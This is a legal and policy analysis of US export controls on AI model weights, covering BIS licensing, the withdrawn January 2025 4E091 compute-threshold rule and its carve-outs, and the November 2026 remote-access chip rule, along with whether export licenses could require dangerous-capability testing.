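# Export Controls on AI Model Weights as a Way to Require Safety Testing

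## How US export controls work and how they could lead to testing

Export controls require the government's permission before certain goods, software and technical knowledge can leave a country or reach foreign nationals inside it. American controls began with weapons and spread to commercial goods during the Second World War, as Cremean recounts in *AI Export Controls* (2025). The US government extended them to artificial intelligence only recently, starting with the chips that train and run AI models. In January 2025 it wrote a rule for the models themselves, which it has since withdrawn.

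If a company needs a license to send an AI model abroad, officials could perhaps withhold the license until someone has tested the model for dangerous abilities. This approach is appealing largely because the licensing power already exists. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that, without broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have no tool except one-off private directives, like the June 2026 order that led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models.

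Three departments handle most US export controls. The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2019) describes a dual-use item as one that has civilian uses as well as uses related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. An AI model that can both debug a bank's software and find a way to break into it fits that description.

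Commerce acts through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which draws its main authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes balancing security and competitiveness as a problem that has occupied Congress for decades, and ECRA reflects that concern. In the Act's statement of policy, now in the U.S. Code, Congress told officials to use export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact and only to the extent necessary.

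### One item through the system

A gravimeter measures small changes in gravity. Oil prospectors use it to find rock formations, and navies can use it to navigate underwater. Suppose a firm in Houston wants to sell one to a customer in Oslo.

The firm first has to establish whether the gravimeter is "subject to the EAR", which means that BIS has jurisdiction over it. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter of the EAR on scope, covers every item in the United States, every US-origin item anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain American parts or are made with American technology. It excludes a few things, including items that another agency alone controls and information and software that have already been published. The gravimeter is clearly subject to the EAR, but BIS treats jurisdiction and licensing separately, so the firm needs a license only if another rule requires one.

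Usually that rule is an entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Gravimeters are under 6A007, where the 6 stands for sensors and the A for equipment. In 4E091, the withdrawn entry for AI models, the 4 stood for computers and the E for technology. The firm may classify the instrument or ask BIS to do it, but the firm is responsible if the classification is wrong. Anything within the EAR that matches no entry is classified as EAR99, and most EAR99 goods can be exported without a license unless the destination, buyer or purpose is a problem.

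The firm next checks the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS's *Part 732*, a guide for exporters, explains that the entry for 6A007 gives three reasons for control: national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The firm looks these up on a chart of countries and needs a license if there is an X against the destination. Even without an X, the firm must check that the buyer is not on a list of restricted parties and does not intend a forbidden use.

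Even where the chart shows an X, a license exception may apply. An exception is a standing permission to export without a license under certain conditions, so no official approves the individual sale. The exporter certifies to BIS that it meets those conditions.

Failing that, the firm applies for a license. BIS's *Part 750* gives the bureau nine days after registering an application to act on it or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval, "with or without conditions or riders", or denial, and a department that doesn't respond counts as having no objection. Disagreements go through a series of committees to a board under the Secretary of Commerce and, in the last resort, to the President. The whole process should take at most 90 days, but several kinds of delay don't count toward that limit, including time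 BIS spends waiting for an applicant to supply information or accept conditions. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), reported that processing had slowed on average amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

BIS could require tests at two points in this last stage. Before it refuses a license, it must send the applicant a notice of its intent to deny, setting out any changes that would lead it to reconsider, and the applicant then has 20 days to respond. Those changes could include testing. BIS could also make testing a condition of a license it grants, and breaking a license condition violates the EAR.

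### What counts as a transfer

BIS defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so the sale to Oslo is an export, and emailing the gravimeter's design files there would be one too. If the Norwegian customer later sends the instrument to Kazakhstan, that is a reexport, and US rules still apply to it. If the customer sells it to another firm in Oslo, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

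A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States "releases", or reveals, controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. If an engineer in Houston shows controlled design documents to a visiting colleague who is a citizen of Brazil, BIS treats this as an export to Brazil. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a physics laboratory in California, gives other everyday examples, such as letting a foreign colleague read specifications or giving hands-on training with controlled equipment. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose. The rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

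End-use controls depend on how an export will be used, so they can cover goods that appear on no list. An ordinary industrial pump that may need no license when sold to a dairy needs one if the buyer makes chemical weapons. BIS's chapter on these controls also covers nuclear and missile programs, certain military and military-intelligence users, and some supercomputers. BIS can invoke many of these controls by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that named exports now require a license. Shipments already on their way when the letter arrives have to stop. Just Security notes that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and does not publish them.

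### Weights, hosted access and open release

An AI model is a file, unlike a gravimeter, which is a heavy object with a serial number. During training, a computer adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, step by step until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. Training a leading model takes many specialized chips and a lot of money, but it produces only the finished weights. To run the model, a computer combines the user's input with the weights in an order set by the model's architecture. It doesn't need the training data or any contact with the developer. The 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore describes the weights and the architecture together as the entire functioning model.

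Anyone who copies the file of a model's weights has the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The new holder still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer used to train it. They can also train it further and remove its refusals and other safeguards in the process, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

A closed-weight model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Outsiders typically send requests through an app or programming interface to a server that holds the weights and returns answers. Users never see the weights, and the provider can refuse requests, watch for misuse or cut users off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and the developer no longer has those controls once someone has done so.

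Where the weights are stored matters a good deal under export law. When a customer in Frankfurt uses a model on a server in Virginia, text crosses the Atlantic but the weights stay in the United States. To serve Germany from a data center in Frankfurt, the American company must first copy the weights there, so the model itself leaves the country, even though the customer may notice only a faster reply.

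### Tests and testers

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can seriously help someone cause grave harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Testers might ask the model to break into a mock computer network or correct errors in a laboratory procedure, then compare its performance with that of experts, or of novices who have only a search engine. They often test a version without safeguards to learn what the model can do, then test the version meant for release to learn how much of that a determined user could still get it to do. The results provide evidence about risk, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

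The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is mainly responsible for this kind of testing within the federal government. CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It evaluates models for national security risks and has worked with developers largely through voluntary agreements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licenses, is also in the Commerce Department, so making a license depend on a CAISI evaluation would at least not require two departments to cooperate.

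The harms that testers look for are also similar to those that Congress wrote ECRA to prevent. The purposes listed in the U.S. Code include keeping items from being used in the spread of weapons of mass destruction, acts of terrorism, or deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. The list does not include product safety for Americans at home.

### The argument in six premises

The case for using export licenses to require testing rests on six premises:

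1. Model weights are an item subject to the EAR. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations* limit "item" to commodities, software and technology. Nobody writes weights line by line as they would a program, and nobody can read them as they would a blueprint, so it takes some argument to say which of the three they are.
2. The transaction is an export, or one of its relatives: a reexport, an in-country transfer or a release. This is easy to show when a company copies weights to a server abroad and much harder when a foreigner merely uses a hosted model.
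3. Some legal route imposes a license requirement. Jurisdiction alone does not, so BIS needs an entry on the control list, an end-use rule, an is-informed letter or some other basis.
4. The license may demand evaluations. BIS can certainly attach conditions. But the example it gives in *Part 750* is a limit on which foreign nationals may receive a technology, and a duty to run experiments on the item before it leaves is a different sort of condition.
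5. No exclusion or constitutional rule defeats the requirement. Published software and technology generally fall outside the EAR. ECRA also bars controls in the U.S. Code on items that a separate emergency-powers statute protects, and the First Amendment may protect weights as speech.
6. The requirement reaches the deployments that matter. A lawful rule would still achieve little if the most dangerous uses of a model involved no licensed transfer.

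The sixth premise depends on the EAR's scope. The EAR governs transfers, including where an item goes, who receives it and for what purpose. In the section of the U.S. Code titled *Authority of the President*, Congress directed the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. Congress also included some activities of Americans, but only those relating to particular things, such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Training a model in Texas is not in itself a transfer or one of the listed activities, and neither is running it for a customer in Ohio who is an American citizen. The EAR contains no general license for building or using an AI model.

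## The January 2025 control on closed model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government put the weights of trained AI models on its export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in a rule that filled 41 pages of the Federal Register. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is mostly about chips, but it also specifies which models were controlled, who abroad could receive them, and on what conditions. Companies never had to comply, because BIS announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it was withdrawing the rule.

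### Why BIS controlled weights

BIS expected the next generation of models to help people do things that had previously required a specialist. A model might give a non-expert a protocol for making a chemical or biological weapon and then help troubleshoot it. It might also run sophisticated cyberattacks. Anyone who wanted to misuse a leading model without its developer's safeguards would have to train one or obtain a copy. Training takes thousands of advanced chips, which BIS was already controlling. The weights are the hard part of a model to obtain, since the architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct.

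Because a developer cannot recall a copied file, BIS thought even one stolen or diverted copy could be extremely dangerous. It saw some risk of theft or diversion even when the recipient was trustworthy and the country was a close ally, so it required a license for every destination.

BIS didn't want to confine the models to the United States, though. American developers might need to store weights abroad to serve foreign customers well, and ECRA required BIS to consider American technological leadership. The rule therefore exempted most companies based in allied countries. It also put no new restrictions on hosted access.

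### The definition and the threshold

The new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Parameters here are the model weights. Operations are the calculations used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and in any later training. The count therefore included fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, but not collecting and cleaning the data.

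BIS classed the weights as technology, although it described AI models elsewhere in the same rule as software programs. The deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code, so this classification extended the control to a developer's own foreign staff. BIS then exempted most of them by requiring no license for permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories. A Brazilian engineer on the staff of a Californian developer could work with the weights without a license, but a visitor employed by a Brazilian university would have needed one.

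BIS chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance because a developer who uses more compute on a given architecture generally gets a better model. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies already stored smaller models all over the world and foreign developers offered them too. It also said it would consider better measures of capability as they appeared.

The technical notes to the entry show how to do the count. For each piece of training data, the computer runs forward through the model, with one multiplication and one addition for each weight. That is 2N operations for a model with N weights. It then works backward to find out how each weight should change, which takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. In a language model the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words:

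operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, just short of the threshold. The model would reach the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, and with 45 trillion the total would be 1.08 × 10^26. Later training counts as well, so a developer who stopped at 40 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned the model on another 2 trillion would also cross the threshold, with a total of 1.008 × 10^26.

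The formula assumes that the model uses every weight for every token, but many large models use only some of them. Since the notes count the operations that training requires, the formula should presumably count only the weights in use. By that count, if a model has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion per token, training it on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold.

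### Distilled models and reinforcement learning

A developer can make a small model much better by training it on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. If only the operations used to train the small model counted, a developer could use distillation to stay under the threshold. Suppose a company has a closed "teacher" model with 500 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens of text, and the company trains a "student" model with 20 billion parameters on them. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or 1.2 percent of the threshold.

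BIS anticipated this and set a rule for counting training operations. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too. The student's developer therefore adds about 10^25 operations for generating the text and 2 × 10^26 for training the teacher. This brings the student's total to about 2.1 × 10^26, so it needs a license, as the teacher does.

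The count changes abruptly at the ten percent line. A student that used the teacher's text for nine percent of its training would count as 1.2 × 10^24 operations again. The developer could also use an open-weight teacher, whose own training did not count. The test would also have been hard to apply to someone who collected a closed model's answers through its public interface. That person might not know how much compute the teacher's training had used, and BIS could hardly tell from the student's weights where the data came from.

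How the control treats reinforcement learning is less clear. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights to favor whatever led to success. The notes to 4E091 do not mention it by name. The operations that adjust the weights surely count as later training, but much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. The ten percent test seems to apply to the attempts, because they are data that the model itself generated and BIS treated different versions of a model as one model. Above ten percent, the computing used to produce the attempts counts, but below it the answer depends on whether producing them is one of the "steps" of training.

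Counting the compute used to generate training data could decide whether a model needs a license. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 37 trillion tokens, then has it produce 4 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. The two rounds of training take 9.84 × 10^25 operations in total, with the second accounting for slightly less than ten percent. Producing the attempts takes another 3.2 × 10^24. The model is over the threshold, at 1.016 × 10^26, only if those operations count.

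Even a perfect count of training operations would have missed much of the improvement that reinforcement learning can produce. A modest amount of reinforcement learning can make a model far better at a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, and a developer who started from 5 × 10^25 operations could add a great deal without needing a license. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer, which adds no training operations. BIS's proxy was most reliable when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more data.

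### The two carve-outs

BIS left published weights out of 4E091, however much compute had gone into training the model, in line with the EAR's general treatment of published technology. It also did so because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". For instance, small companies had built leading translation tools on open models, and independent researchers used open models to study safety.

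This left the question of what to do when a company trains an open model further and keeps the result to itself. A 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had described open base models becoming closed consumer products in this way. BIS exempted these closed models unless the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gave the first number as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5 × 10^25.) The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, took the benchmark figure to be the compute used to train the most advanced open model.

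So if a company started from an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 of its own, the total would reach the threshold but the model would stay exempt. If it added 3 × 10^25, it would need a license to export the result.

The second exemption covered closed models weaker than the strongest open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal such a model when they could download a better one. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg pointed out that this exempted even some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

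The entry set a threshold based on the most capable open model, as identified by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The threshold was the number of operations someone would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt, regardless of how its capabilities compared with the open model's. If the threshold was 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 needed no license, even if its developer had used secret methods to make it better than the open one. This was a real possibility, since BIS itself wrote that closed developers had proprietary methods that got more out of the same compute.

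BIS specified that the number should not fall as training methods improved, so the exemption could only grow. A company could decide for itself whether its model qualified, relying on guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). It could also ask BIS to classify the model.

### Who could receive controlled weights

Everyone else needed a license or a license exception. The only exception available for weights was a new one called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. It depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters, or where its ultimate parent company did. The eligible places were the United States and the following:

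- Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
- Canada
- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom

A company from one of these places could receive the weights anywhere except Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. But it had to store them in a facility that met BIS's security standards.

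Some examples show how much ownership mattered:

| Recipient of the weights | Result |
|---|---|
| German company, in Frankfurt | No license needed if storage is secure |
| American company, in São Paulo | No license needed if storage is secure |
| Brazilian company, in São Paulo | License needed, presumption of denial |
| Brazilian company, in Frankfurt | License needed, presumption of denial |
| American company, in Shanghai | License needed, presumption unclear |

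Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. BIS was inconsistent about when this applied. One passage of its explanation applied the presumption to every application for these weights, while another presumed approval for the listed allies and denial everywhere else. The regulation itself set a presumption of denial only for recipients with headquarters or parent companies outside the listed places, and none for the rest, which is why the Shanghai case is unclear. Law firms' summaries for clients also differed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) mentioned only the presumption of denial, while ArentFox Schiff described a presumption of approval for allied countries.

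The confusion would have had little effect on large American developers. They could use the exception to copy weights to their own data centers abroad without an official having to review the transfer first. BIS required buyers of chips under the same exception to sign a certification but required nothing similar from recipients of weights.

### Weights trained abroad and on American clouds

A control limited to American models would have given developers a reason to train elsewhere. BIS therefore extended its jurisdiction through a foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under the EAR because they were made with American technology or equipment. Weights produced abroad were subject to the EAR if they met the definition in 4E091 and the developer had trained them on advanced chips or servers that were also subject to the EAR. BIS found that many foreign developers of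 advanced models used such chips.

Suppose a French company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Paris, on chips of American design. The weights would be subject to American rules even if no American ever handled them. The company could send them to a German firm under the AIA exception, but it would need an American license to send them to a Brazilian one. The rules would still apply if the company later fine-tuned the model on other hardware or quantized it, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. They would not apply if the company had trained the model entirely on chips outside the EAR.

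BIS also worried about foreign companies that rent computing power inside the United States. Renting it does not itself export the weights, but the customer may send the finished model home. BIS added this situation to its "red flags", the warning signs that exporters should look into. When a cloud company helped train a 4E091 model for a customer with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed places, BIS presumed a "substantial risk" that the weights would leave the country without a license. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and if so either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A cloud company that did nothing could be liable for aiding and abetting if the customer broke the rules.

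ArentFox Schiff warned that this could become a "vast expansion" of the EAR, because it applied to a service sold inside the United States to an American subsidiary of a foreign company. But the red flag did not ban the training. A customer would not have needed a license if it kept the weights in the United States and showed them only to people who didn't require one.

BIS also restricted training at data centers abroad through a separate program, which let operators with prior approval import large numbers of advanced chips. These operators needed BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model outside the listed places or for a customer based outside them. They could fine-tune an existing 4E091 model outside those places if this took no more than 25 percent of its original training operations, and they could run models for customers.

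### The security standards

BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet the security standards for storing weights. It organized these in three groups.

The first covered the building and its computer systems. The data center had to meet requirements based on FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

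The second group dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used, log how people used the systems, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow programming interface. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Copying it in six months would require about 51 kilobytes per second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

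The third group covered staff. Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access, exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and run a program to detect insider threats.

### What the rule asked about the model itself

These provisions did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities before exporting it. The conditions concerned where the weights would be, who owned the company that held them, and how well that company protected them. A developer could send an untested model to its own data center in São Paulo if the facility met the security requirements, such as having no windows in the server room.

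The closest thing to an evaluation was the benchmark comparison in the second carve-out. It only determined whether a closed model needed a license, and it measured general ability. A model's scores on common benchmarks would not show whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. The rule also set no result that a model had to achieve, with or without its safeguards.

BIS did expect the control to help with safety work indirectly. It hoped that slowing the spread of each new generation of models would allow time for "a fuller understanding of the risks" and for developers to build protections. But it didn't require developers to use the time that way.

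Officials might have asked for tests when they reviewed individual applications, since BIS planned to consider the model's performance as well as the destination and the recipient's security commitments. But the AIA exception exempted the most likely exports from review. BIS would have had to require tests for those exports in the terms of the exception, as it did with the guards and the outside assessors. Because the rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access, a developer could also have served the same untested model to users worldwide from a data center in the United States.

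### Objections and BIS's answers

Much of the opposition was about chips. Executives in the chip and AI industries said the rule would hold back development, according to Morrison Foerster, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips they needed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments on the rule as a whole.

On weights, ArentFox Schiff complained mainly about the burden of compliance. It suggested that comparing a closed model with the best open one might give companies "a headache (or nightmares)", and thought that even companies that qualified for an exception could find it expensive to work out their status. BIS had tried to answer such complaints in the rule itself, arguing that a control confined to the most advanced models would leave the vast majority of AI trade unaffected, and delaying compliance by four months so that companies could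 prepare. That seems a fair answer for most of the industry, but less so for the few developers near the threshold, who would have had to interpret the notes on distillation and later training.

A more basic objection was that the rule controlled the wrong models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exclusion for open weights left most open-source development outside the controls. BIS also stated in its data center standards that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights". A company might therefore have to guard a model around the clock but still be free to post it online. BIS defended the exclusion on the grounds that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, which was a judgment about the technology as of January 2025.

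The fixed threshold was also likely to become less useful with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A threshold of 10^26 operations might cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss a later one that matched it with a tenth of the compute. BIS largely accepted this. It expected increasingly powerful models to become available from foreign sources and thought controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective, so it could hope only for a delay.

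By the summer of 2026, the gap between open and closed models had narrowed a great deal. According to an essay in the magazine Palladium, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed about as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's Fable. BIS's second carve-out treated American and foreign open models alike. If the rule had still been in force, K3's release would probably have raised the effective threshold, perhaps by enough to exempt closed American models as capable as Fable. Any testing requirement tied to 4E091 would then have lapsed for those models too, however dangerous they were.

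## How the weights control was withdrawn and what remained

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule containing the weights control, and told its officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed it as part of a rule about who may use advanced chips. The weights control was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce issued its order against Anthropic in June 2026, although people often treat the May 2025 announcement as the repeal.

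### The announcement of May 2025

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) appeared on May 13, two days before companies had to comply with the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and promised to issue a replacement rule later.

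These complaints were mostly about chips. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, written in 2025 by a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, notes that Iceland, Israel and much of the European Union were outside the tier of countries that could freely buy American AI chips. Companies with data center projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India had also lobbied against the rule. The announcement doesn't mention weights, and BIS gave no sign that it had changed its mind about the danger of stolen weights.

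BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, also about chips. One warned companies that using certain Huawei chips could violate US rules, and another listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China. The third, on chips used to train AI models, matters more for weights and is discussed below. The law firm Steptoe saw this as a change of strategy rather than a broad retreat from export controls on AI. The older chip controls were still in force, and BIS apparently meant to interpret them broadly.

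### Eighteen months on the books

BIS had added 4E091 to the Code of Federal Regulations by publishing a rule, and it had to publish another to remove it, because a press release doesn't amend a regulation. Until it did, Kessler's instruction governed only what enforcement officials did.

The eCFR, the online edition of the code, still contained the control. On June 8, 2026, four days before Commerce sent its order to Anthropic, the section *Regional stability* included a license requirement for 4E091 weights "to all destinations worldwide". On August 7, the section *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still contained the license exception for weights, including its requirement for secure storage.

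During this period, the regulations still required an American developer to get a license before sending closed frontier weights to a Brazilian company, but the government had promised not to enforce them. The developer would probably have been safe sending the weights without a license, although the officials who made the promise could have withdrawn it.

Lawyers were cautious about what this meant. In June 2025, Morrison Foerster told clients in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS had not specifically addressed the status of the weights controls. It could not tell whether BIS would abandon them or reintroduce them in another form. A year later, Mayer Brown still referred to a "non-enforcement policy" in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

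The chip controls also caused confusion. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump officials disputed whether a loophole had ever existed.

Commerce could in theory have revived 4E091 for its June order. Instead, as Mayer Brown explains, it relied on an ECRA provision on emerging technologies and an EAR rule on military intelligence. Kessler had called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", so enforcing one of them would have been awkward. Reviving the control also wouldn't have achieved what Commerce wanted, because the January 2025 rule put no new restrictions on hosted access.

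### What the November 2026 rule controls

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally removed the weights control, though its main purpose is to stop companies from renting computing power they could not buy. A Chinese company cannot receive advanced American chips without a US license, but it could often rent the same chips in a data center in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that export controls had not previously barred data centers from offering this access.

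The weights control had dealt with this problem indirectly, through a red flag that gave American cloud companies reason to be wary of training frontier models for Chinese customers. The National Law Review article pointed out in 2025 that dropping the rule would reopen the loophole. In November 2026 BIS closed it by controlling the chips, but did not replace the restrictions on sending American weights abroad.

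Under the new rule, a company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will supply significant computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Because the license covers the shipment or transfer of the chips, BIS did not need to declare that renting out a computer is an export.

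The requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. Suppose a Malaysian data center buys chips to serve local banks, then starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese AI company. The data center then needs a license for the new use, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because it doesn't think they pose the same threat.

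Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount: 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. With 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

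At that speed, performing the 10^26 operations that used to bring a model under 4E091 would take a little over four years, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their peak speed. A data center below the threshold could therefore still help a Chinese customer run or fine-tune a model, but training a frontier model there would be very slow. BIS adds together data centers that are linked to share work, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's work among them.

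The second main change is that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. BIS exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter reports the shipments. It also tightened the rules for factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers.

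None of this governs who may hold an American model. A data center in Malaysia may need a license if a Chinese company rents enough of its chips to run an open-weight Chinese model, even though no American weights are involved. But under the November rule, an American developer needs no license for the weights when it sells a copy of its best closed model to a company in São Paulo. In January 2025, BIS would have refused that sale by default. The Brazilian company might still struggle to run the model, since its supplier would need a license to send it advanced chips.

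American developers have even more freedom. They can copy weights to their own data centers in São Paulo without meeting the security standards in the withdrawn rule. They may also be able to bring in the chips without a license.

### Whether anything on weights survived

BIS removed 4E091 and several license exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm identifies two parts of the January 2025 rule that BIS kept: a license exception for manufacturing advanced chips, and a provision that extends US jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chips to every destination.

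The other provisions on weights all depended on 4E091. The worldwide license requirement applied to items "specified in ECCN 4E091", and so did the exception for allied companies. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also used the entry to define which foreign-made weights came under American jurisdiction. Without the entry, any reference to weights that remained in the regulations would have nothing to refer to.

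BIS doesn't seem to have considered the end of the weights control important in itself. It didn't mention weights in its summary of the November rule or in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

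### How unpublished weights are classified now

Once again, as before January 2025, no entry on the Commerce Control List names model weights. If unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, they are therefore EAR99, the category for items that match no entry, unless an entry written for something else covers them. For example, 4D004 covers software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software". That entry would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model that can also write code, but a model fine-tuned specifically to produce cyberattacks might fit it better.

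It is less certain that weights are subject to the EAR at all. In 2025, BIS largely avoided this problem by giving weights their own entry under technology. Without that entry, officials have to rely on general definitions. Mayer Brown notes that technology means information necessary ("required", in the EAR's wording) for the development, production or use of something else. The firm adds that Commerce's order to Anthropic did not identify what the models were required for.

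For most exports, this uncertainty about whether the weights are EAR99 or outside the EAR makes no practical difference. In either case, a developer can copy an unpublished frontier model to a data center in Frankfurt without a license, so BIS has no application to review and no license to which it could attach a testing requirement. BIS would first have to start requiring a license, either from everyone or from a particular company.

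The uncertainty matters more if the recipient is dangerous, because the EAR's end-use controls, also called catch-all controls, apply even to EAR99 items if the exporter knows about the forbidden use. If weights are EAR99, an American developer would need a license to send them to a Brazilian company it knew was buying them for Chinese military intelligence. If they are outside the EAR, the control on exporting items wouldn't apply.

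"Knowledge" here includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and a company that deliberately avoids the evidence still counts as knowing. But these controls depend on the recipient and the use, so a developer could send an untested model to an ordinary foreign bank without a license, even if the model was very good at finding ways to break into computers.

BIS explained how the catch-all controls could apply to AI in the third guidance document from May 2025, *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It listed three activities that might require a license:

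- sending advanced chips to a cloud company that will use them to train models for companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country
- transferring chips already abroad to someone who will use them in this way
- an American person or company providing support that may assist such training

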